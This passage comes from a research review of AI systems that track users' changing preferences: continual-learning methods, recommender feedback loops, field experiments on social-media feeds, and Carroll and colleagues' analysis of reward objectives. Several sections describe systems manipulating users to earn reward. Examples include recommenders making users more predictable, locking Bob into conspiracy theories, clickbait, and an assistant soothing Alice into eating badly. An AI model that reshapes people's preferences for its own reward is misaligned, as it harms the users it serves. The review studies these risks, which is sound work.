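The simulated users made these tasks easier than real use. Another language model played each user and was told to comment only on the preferences in its profile, so the replies were direct evidence of the preferences to be learned. Jin and colleagues found that most real messages are not feedback, and real users also ask for things they want only once. Someone who wants one email in a formal tone may not want the next one to be formal, and the token scores don't distinguish a one-time request from a lasting preference.

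SDPO was also used to train models on about 14,000 real conversations. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2, the test of instruction following, but its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

### Catastrophic forgetting

That drop was small, but training on one kind of data after another can cause much larger ones. Each update depends only on the examples in the current batch, so if those are all about tone, nothing in the calculation protects the weights that help with maths.

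*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six alignment datasets in turn, covering qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Its main measure, backward transfer, takes the model's final score on each earlier task, subtracts its score just after training on that task, and averages the results. A negative number means the model has forgotten. Each score below is the average of three measures of answer quality.

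| Training method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| Replay of stored examples from earlier tasks | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| L2P, which learns prompts for the tasks | +1.85 | 18.81 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| All six tasks together | not applicable | 38.00 |

L2P learned little and so had little to forget, which gave it the best backward transfer but the worst final score. LifeAlign came close to the result of training on all the data at once, which isn't possible for a system that learns from a continuing stream of users.

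LifeAlign combines replay with two other techniques. The first reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the user's preferred answer being better. That factor is 0.81 when p is 0.1 and 0.01 when p is 0.9.

The second technique edits the weight update after each task. It first removes small components that are probably noise. It then halves the part of the remaining update that overlaps with the directions of earlier updates, and adds the result to the model. In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, this technique did the most to prevent forgetting.

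The six tasks did not include a direct reversal of an earlier preference, and LifeAlign's protection could hinder one. An update that exactly undoes an earlier update lies entirely in the overlapping part, so LifeAlign would halve it. Replay has a similar problem, since stored examples of the old preference would keep training the model to follow it.

In *AIF-GEN*, Mohammadzadeh, Chmura and colleagues present software for testing such cases separately. It generates artificial preference data in which users' requests, their preferences, or both change, either suddenly or gradually. In experiments on the paper's 18 datasets, the best algorithm depended on the kind of change.

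Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also found that training scores can be misleading. They compared PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with CPPO, a version designed for continual learning. On a model with half a billion parameters, CPPO generally scored higher during training, but its advantage disappeared on examples held out of training.

### Lasting changes and passing ones

Tracking methods respond to a change in the evidence whether or not the user has changed. Ines's fish recipes might be for a guest. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, try to identify the examples that show a lasting change and train only on those. The main model stays frozen, and each user has an adapter, a small set of extra weights that learns her style. For each new text the user writes, SPRInG calculates a drift score:

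S = (log p_base − log p_user) + log p_base

Here p_base is the probability that the main model gives to the text, and p_user is the probability with the user's adapter switched on, both averaged over tokens on the log scale. The bracketed part measures novelty and is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the main model does. The last term measures quality and is low for garbled text. In each period, SPRInG updates the adapter on the 30% of texts with the highest scores. It also stores up to 50 texts that the updated adapter still predicts badly, and retrieves the relevant ones when writing for the user.

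Kim and Kim tested SPRInG on two tasks, writing paper abstracts and writing product reviews, with 100 real users' histories for each. They divided each history into five periods. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated text shares with what the user wrote.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Best earlier continual learning method | 0.337 | 0.312 |
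| SPRInG | 0.350 | 0.326 |
| Adapter only, trained on all new texts | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Adapter only, trained on a random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Adapter only, trained on the top 30% by drift score | 0.324 | 0.313 |

The last three rows isolate the effect of selecting texts. For abstracts, half the gain over training on every text came from training on fewer texts. For reviews, selecting by drift score gave almost the same results as selecting at random. Ranking by novelty alone or quality alone worked about as well as combining them. SPRInG as a whole improves the writing, but these results are weak evidence that its drift score can recognise a lasting change.

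In a test of abrupt change, Kim and Kim replaced two periods of a user's history with a stranger's and then brought the original user back. SPRInG's ROUGE-1 score never fell more than 0.007 below its score with the original history. But the test also measured success on the stranger's texts during those two periods, so it rewarded SPRInG for following the stranger. For Ines's guest, the assistant should help with the fish without changing Ines's long-term profile. Kim and Kim acknowledge that temporary noise or a sudden change of topic can produce "false drift".

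A system has less to guess when users correct it explicitly. *Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studies software that picks one option from a list. The user then either accepts the choice or "revokes" it by naming a better one. (Revoking here means correcting a choice, not withdrawing permission.) The model that scores the options stays frozen. For each user, the system stores counts of past choices and some numbers that adjust the scores, using at most 324 bytes.

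Suppose the system labels a film a comedy and the user changes this to thriller. The system increases its count for thrillers, then corrects its stored numbers by the smallest amount that would put thriller ahead of comedy by a set margin, up to a limit. If thriller is already that far ahead, those numbers stay the same. The system calculates one set of scores from the counts and corrections together and another from the corrections alone, and gives more weight to whichever set has made fewer mistakes for this user. Nobody could read a preference directly from the stored numbers, but clearing them restores the original behaviour.

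Jev-DLC had an accuracy of 44.83% on 711 choices by 92 users, with 15 film tags to choose from, compared with 39.44% for the frozen model. A simpler method, putting the user's last four pieces of feedback in the model's prompt, was right 42.40% of the time. Jev-DLC's 2.43-point advantage over this method could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.33 to 6.30.

Much of the benefit came from knowing which tags a user tended to choose. Adding simple counts of past choices to the frozen model gave 43.74% accuracy, and discounting older choices raised this only to 43.87%. Feng and colleagues also tested Jev-DLC on artificial data in which preferences partly shifted. It was right 23.05% of the time, compared with 24.02% for the frozen model, though this test had only eight users. One likely weakness is that Jev-DLC's counts never give older choices less weight. A user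 who has chosen comedies 50 times must choose thrillers 50 times before the two counts are equal. So far, Jev-DLC looks better suited to remembering stable preferences than to following changing ones.

### Where change comes from, and what recent evidence is worth

The bandit results assume that change comes from outside the system. In Besbes and colleagues' model, the average rewards change independently of which options the system chooses. Son and colleagues also attribute drift to external causes, such as new information and cultural trends.

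Dynamic regret becomes hard to interpret if the system itself changes what people want. Suppose Ines came to like fish because the system showed her fish recipes for weeks. A competitor that had shown her other recipes would have left her with different preferences, so regret would no longer compare how well the two satisfy the same preferences. A system could also reduce its measured regret by making her preferences easier to satisfy.

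Sliding windows and discounting also rely on newer evidence being more accurate. This is a problem when old preferences return. Someone who wants salads every summer and soup every winter will have to retrain a system with a short memory twice a year. It is also a problem when recent behaviour is unusual because the user is ill, in a hurry or cooking for somebody else. And some old statements should outweigh any number of recent clicks. If a user said two years ago that she was allergic to nuts, the system should not discard that because she has since opened ten recipes for pecan pie.

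## When the system changes the preferences it learns from

A recommender produces much of the evidence it learns from, because people can click only on what it shows them, and their clicks influence what it shows next. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter ranked tweets in April 2023. Its algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking tweets this way treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see them. But a user who clicks on a lot of fish recipes may like fish, or the system may have shown them little else.

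### Two equally liked recipes

Suppose a user likes two recipes, A and B, equally, and each starts with one click. In each round, the system shows one recipe, with a probability equal to its share of all clicks, and the user clicks on it. Each recipe starts with a 50% chance of being shown, but if A appears first, it then has two of the three clicks and a two-thirds chance of appearing next.

The chance of seeing A, then A, then B is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A also have a chance of 1/12 each, so the chance that A appears exactly twice in three rounds is 1/4. It is equally likely to appear three times, once or never. The same pattern holds for any number of rounds n. A particular order in which A appears k times has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the chance that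 A appears k times is:

n!/(k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

Because this doesn't depend on k, A's share of the clicks settles in the long run at a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A has a 10% chance of ending above 90%, and so does B. So in one case out of five, the record shows a strong preference for one recipe, although the user has none. The first few rounds matter most. If A appears first, its chance of ending above 90% rises to 19%, and B's falls to 1%.

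This is a measurement error, because nothing about the user has changed. Here the system could correct it by dividing each recipe's clicks by the number of times it appeared, which gives both a click rate of 100%. It could also show her both recipes equally often for a while. If she still clicks on them equally, only the record was wrong. If she now prefers A, she has changed, but showing that the system caused the change would require comparing her with similar users who saw a different mix.

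Pooled data adds a third possibility, that the mix of users has changed. If clicks on vegetarian recipes fall across the whole service, users may have lost interest in the recipes, or vegetarians may have left the service.

### Incentives to change the users

If a developer judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the latter by changing their interests or driving the unpredictable ones away. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this second method. It defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents crashes and so alters the data it will later learn from.

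If training rewards only the current prediction, the system shouldn't learn to make users more predictable, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden because the training method doesn't lead the system to exploit it, even though doing so would improve performance. They built two small tests to check whether a different training method could reveal it.

The first test is a prediction problem with two random targets that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other in the next round. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now to get smaller errors later.

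The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. Training counts only the immediate reward, so the agent should defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up reward now for reward later, and it fails the test.

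Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each still trained only on immediate results, but those that had happened to invest in the future scored better later, so the selection step copied them.

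Systems can also fail the second test without selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed it in three of five runs with no selection step, cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it often compared cooperating after cooperation (a reward of 0) with defecting after defection (−0.5). This made it overestimate the immediate reward of cooperating relative to defecting.

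Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. Any future benefit a learner creates then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a small population with very frequent selection, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

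Context swapping did not work in a third experiment, a simulated news recommender. In this simulation, showing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less. Some change was therefore expected, and the experiment measured whether population-based training added to it. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests move faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. Within a few hundred steps, the readership typically narrowed to a single type. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, so a test on a less accurate recommender would have missed the problem.

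In these toy problems, a developer creates an incentive to change users without changing the reward. A company could create a similar incentive by trying several ranking algorithms and keeping the one with the best user retention, since retention depends on effects that build up over weeks. Krueger and colleagues did not test that case.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement has a clear incentive to change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that doing so can increase the recommender's reward if people's new preferences lead to more engagement later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating such shifts before releasing a recommender and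 training it to avoid them.

The method represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers u, and each item as another list x. The item's value to the user is xᵀu, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Users are more likely to choose items with higher values. Nobody can observe u directly, so a neural network learns to estimate it from records of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose. To forecast how a new recommender would change a user's preferences, the software lets the recommender pick items for a simulated user, predicts her choice, adds that choice to her history and repeats the process.

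The developer also has to decide which shifts to discourage. Carroll and colleagues use two rough baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random. They then train the recommender to raise the sum of three values:

xᵀu_now + xᵀu_initial + xᵀu_random

The first measure is ordinary engagement. The other two estimate how much she would value the same item if her tastes had not changed, or had changed only under random recommendations. A recommender that gains engagement by reshaping her tastes scores high on the first measure and low on the other two. The table gives the total for each measure, averaged over simulated histories.

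| Recommender trained for | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with the two extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-run engagement produced the most engagement, but what users chose had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. Adding the two extra terms fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

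The figures in the table assume access to the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used the neural network's estimates instead, the extra terms still worked, and the network still ranked the recommenders correctly, though its individual estimates were less reliable. For one recommender trained without the extra terms, its estimate of the value by preferences under random recommendations was 1.48, but the true figure was −1.83.

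All of these results come from simulated users, because nobody can check such an estimate against a real person's true preferences. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would gain by shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real service. Random recommendations are an imperfect baseline because they reflect whatever is in the catalogue. If most of a service's recipes contained fish, random recommendations might also move Ines towards fish. The method discourages any shift that departs from its two baselines, so it can discourage changes that users would welcome.

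### Evidence from real users

Most of the field evidence concerns politics. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents of the reader or the tweet's author (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other political side (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less (0.18), so engagement poorly predicted which political tweets people said they wanted. The audit measured responses at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether anyone's views changed permanently.

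Experiments that altered people's feeds have found small changes in attitude. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in the summer of 2024. They used a language model to pick out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility. Moving these posts down the feed made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel group, adding such posts made people 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came close to zero.

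*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five ranking methods, which made changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. On average, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell a little on Facebook and Reddit and rose a little on X.

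Other experiments have found little or no change. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. In half of the conditions, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the previous video. In the other half, the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides.

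The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12, but they barely changed opinions. Among people who already leaned one way, the only significant effect on opinions was a shift of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, for conservatives in one experiment. Attitudes also did not change substantially in the fourth experiment, which assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos.

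The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so they are good evidence against a large immediate effect. They are weaker evidence about long use, because sessions averaged only 23 minutes. With four choices per person, a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to about half a video each. Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users.

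Academics working with Meta also found no effect on political attitudes when they replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. A later experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. It randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no measurable effect on these opinions. Neither switch changed users' party allegiance or their hostility to the other party.

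The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm led its new users to follow more conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already chosen. In the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people newly exposed to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting. A recommendation can thus affect what users see even after they switch the algorithm off, because they still follow the accounts it led them to. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and because they had chosen it, they may differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure.

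These studies conflict less than they appear to. Ranking readily changes what people see and watch, while attitudes move slightly or not at all over days or months. The experiments show that a feed can influence people, but none tests the incentive that Krueger and Carroll and their colleagues describe, in which a recommender learns to influence people because doing so raises its reward.

### Random items, questionnaires and user controls

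Showing some items at random helps to correct measurement errors. Suppose the system in the two-recipe example picks a recipe at random in 10% of rounds. The shares then drift back towards 50%, but very slowly, because the other 90% of rounds keep reinforcing any imbalance. On average, the total number of clicks must grow about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to halve an imbalance. Analysing the random rounds separately is much faster. After 1,000 rounds, the roughly 100 random ones alone would usually put each recipe's share between 40% and 60%.

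Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations only as a baseline in simulation, so their results don't show how much an occasional random item would annoy real users or improve the system's estimate of their preferences. Better measurement also can't reverse a change that has already happened in the person.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, uses to ask viewers directly about their satisfaction. After someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" may appear below it, with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, so the company receives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

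These answers would have almost no influence if Kuaishou simply mixed them with its data on clicks and watch time, so it trains a separate part of the model on them and uses that part to steer the main ranking as new answers arrive. This consistently improved measures of satisfaction in A/B tests, and Kuaishou now uses it in its live service. Li and colleagues also found that viewers engaged less than usual with videos they said dissatisfied them. This agreement between answers and behaviour is reassuring, although a questionnaire adds most where the two disagree.

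A question about one video can't detect an induced preference shift. If months of recommendations have changed what someone enjoys, she can truthfully say she is satisfied. Ranking by stated preferences can also have side effects. Milli and colleagues reordered about 20 tweets for each user by whether the user wanted to see tweets like them. The resulting selection was less angry and partisan, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many attacks on the other side.

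User controls, such as a "Do not recommend" button or a chronological feed, let people overrule the algorithm. The experiment on X tested the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological one. Switching to the chronological feed reduced engagement by about 0.06 standard deviations, a change that could be due to chance, and did not change political opinions. The switch removed the algorithm's ranking but kept the list of followed accounts that the algorithm had helped to build. A platform could give users more control over that influence by showing them which accounts they began to follow after a recommendation and offering to unfollow them.

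## Which preferences to serve when they change

Better measurement can show what someone wants today, but not whether today's wishes should override earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper on changing preferences with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either refuse her current request or break an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

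In a second version of the story, the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than continually urging her to eat well, so it soothes them. She ends up eating badly and truly content, though the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

### A model in which preferences can change

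Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, and one fixed reward function determines all the rewards. In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the person's reward function can change along the way, and the system's actions can change it. Formally, it has five parts:

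M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of conditions the person's mind can be in. Each condition θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value she places, in condition θ, on the system taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s and condition θ, leads to state s′ and condition θ′, so it includes the action's effect on the person.

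R_θ also applies to steps at which Alice is in a condition other than θ. For example, the Alice who sets the rule can evaluate the meal that a later Alice will order, and the later Alice can evaluate the rule. Any course of events therefore has a separate total score for each version of Alice. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all of these scores.

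Even if θ is included in the state and one reward function depends on it, someone still has to decide whether tonight's meal is judged by tonight's evaluation or last month's. The new difficulty is deciding which total to maximize, because once that is chosen, the problem can always be written as an ordinary MDP, with a reward of zero at every step until the last and the chosen total at the end.

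### The conspiracy example

Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original views at the next step. His evaluations are:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

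Suppose the system maximises the sum of real-time rewards, meaning that Bob's views at each step determine the reward for that step. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 once and +100 at every later step:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing the theories scores 0. Over three, showing the theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. With any horizon longer than two steps, the system therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. This happens because his original objection counts only once, while his approval after he has changed counts at every later step.

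A defender of real-time reward could reply that if Bob's original objection is so serious, it should have a larger number that grows with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to strategic voting. If the original Bob may raise his numbers to win, so may the conspiracy theorist, and both could keep raising them indefinitely.

The dispute arises because adding the numbers assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially values inaction at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she values inaction at 25 and further influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Because the influenced version rates both options higher, maximising real-time reward leads the system to influence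 her, which neither version of her wants.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluations count. The last column shows what each would do to Bob if he starts with his original views.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Influences him if the horizon exceeds two steps |
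| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Influences him, even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-shift reward | The person she would have been by then if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Leaves him alone |
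| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the developer selects | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could exist, each with a veto | Leaves him alone |

Final reward relies on the idea that people judge better in hindsight, but the system can influence the preferences they will judge with. After a single step, Bob values what happened at +100 if the system has made him a conspiracy theorist, but at only +10 if it has left him alone. Training on ratings that people give after reading an answer has a similar weakness, because the answer may have flattered or misled them.

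Initial reward protects Bob only if the system learned his preferences before he became a conspiracy theorist. If he already was one, the policy that scores best on initial reward is to keep showing him the theories and to draw him back in if he recovers. This is preference lock-in, called reward lock-in in the paper. Retraining on new feedback may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Lock-in can also look like good service. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

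*Static vs Dynamic Alignment* distinguishes systems that serve what a user wanted during training from systems that serve what the user wants now. It favours the second kind, but judges that training is more likely to produce the first. Following present preferences would at least let users change their minds. It would also mean showing conspiracy videos to a user who wants them, regardless of how he came to want them.

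Judging by the original preferences can even push someone away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Initial reward favours talking him into becoming a poet and keeping him one, at a real-time reward of −10 per step. Natural-shift reward favours the same, because Derek would remain an ambitious non-poet if the system did nothing, and every step is scored by the preferences he would have then.

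The constrained objective rules out such pressure by requiring preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. That requirement would also prohibit a language tutor from making a pupil fond of French. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is inaction.

With privileged reward, the developer needs a reason to trust one version of the person over the others. A popular choice is the better-informed version. If Alice drops her rule because she has learned that an occasional burger is harmless, her new preference is arguably better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this reasoning fails when a person's values themselves change, through drift, a decision or a transforming experience, because the later preferences are then no more informed or rational than the earlier ones.

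ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability, avoids choosing. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. The rule permits some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would welcome a push either way, because the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying stuck is worst.

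Such agreement is rare because the condition gives a veto to every version that any policy could produce, including one that only manipulation would create. Where the versions disagree strongly, as Bob's do, only inaction meets the condition. ParetoUD is the safest of the eight, but an assistant that followed it strictly would often be useless.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

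Influencing a user often lowers the system's reward at first and raises it later, so a natural remedy is to make the system ignore future reward. This works for Bob in his initial state, because influencing him then lowers the immediate reward by 100. It fails when influence raises the reward immediately, as clickbait does.

The following numbers illustrate the clickbait example in Carroll and colleagues. Suppose a trusting reader values an ordinary news story at 2 and a clickbait story at 3. After one clickbait story, she becomes permanently disillusioned and values ordinary stories at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that maximizes only the value of the next story shows her clickbait first, then ordinary news. Over ten stories, the total value is 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, compared with 20 if it had shown only ordinary news.

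A system that plans all ten stories together does better, earning 21, but it saves a clickbait story for the end, when no later loss of trust counts. If it replans after each story, always looking at least two stories ahead, it never reaches an end and always shows ordinary news. Initial reward gives the worst result here because it judges every step by the trusting reader's preferences. Her later disillusionment never counts against the system, so it shows clickbait forever.

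It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the whole viewing session would last. The system chose one video at a time, but the length of the session depended on what the viewer and the recommender would do next. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the results of its latest policy, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real services are more complicated, and nobody has yet measured how far the result applies to them. Still, the result means that a system that learns continually can acquire long-term incentives even if no single update contains them.

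For long horizons, the paper has a theorem. It concerns a person with two possible reward functions in a world without chance. A particular action switches her from the first to the second, and there is no way back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run, with each step judged by the person as she then is. Suppose that, for some positive ε:

r̄(after the switch) − r̄(best policy that never switches her) > ε

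Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximise real-time reward make the switch, because reaching it loses a fixed amount of reward while the benefit keeps growing. If the loss is 1,000 and the advantage is 0.5 per step, influence yields a net gain after roughly 2,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can recover, but the same arithmetic applies to his case.

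The theorem doesn't show that the influence is bad, since a teacher who gets a child to love reading also accepts an early loss for a lasting benefit. A longer horizon doesn't always favour influence either. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 twice and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who lengthens the horizon to discourage clickbait might make a slower kind of influence, such as encouraging addiction, worthwhile for the system.

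### What counts as doing nothing

Three of the eight objectives compare the system's behaviour with inaction, but a recommender has to show something. Researchers have used chronological feeds, random items, rival algorithms and no platform at all as the neutral case. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

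The choice of comparison matters for Alice too. Refusing to order her food is not an intervention compared with the assistant doing nothing, but it is one compared with a world in which she has no assistant, because there she would order the food herself. The more she has come to rely on the assistant for such errands, the more the two comparisons differ.

Even a well-defined baseline may not deserve much weight. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral. They also review work showing that existing preferences can come from addiction, misinformation or unequal treatment. Someone who has learned to ask for little would keep doing so if left alone, so a system that only preserved the natural development of her preferences would preserve that habit too.

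Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define, and suggest extra caution about influence where defining it is especially hard. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't supply a baseline. Comparing a system with several alternatives can still show what the system changes, but not whether those changes are acceptable.

### Education and manipulation

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she values a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

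These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change Diana in the same way. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But a general objective that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike. A system that maximizes real-time reward over three steps influences both people, while one that maximizes initial reward influences neither.

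An obvious objection is that the model omits the facts that matter. Diana may have signed up for a trainer who told her the truth, while nobody asked Bob whether he wanted to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies on an incomplete description, but doubt that developers could record every relevant fact for a system with open-ended uses. Their result therefore shows only that preferences and their dynamics are not enough to separate education from manipulation. A record that also included consent and deception could separate many cases, although people would still have to make the moral judgment that these are what count.

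*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Several of the eight objectives avoid causing illegitimate changes by preventing legitimate ones. An assistant that never lets Alice revise her rule would be obstructing her, even though it would not be manipulating her.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that a system should give different weights to old and new judgements when a change is legitimate, for example because the person has thought the matter through. If her answers merely vary at random, training that tolerates noise is more suitable. To choose between these approaches, the developer needs to know why the answers changed, and cannot learn this from the methods for tracking drift.

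### Earlier and later selves

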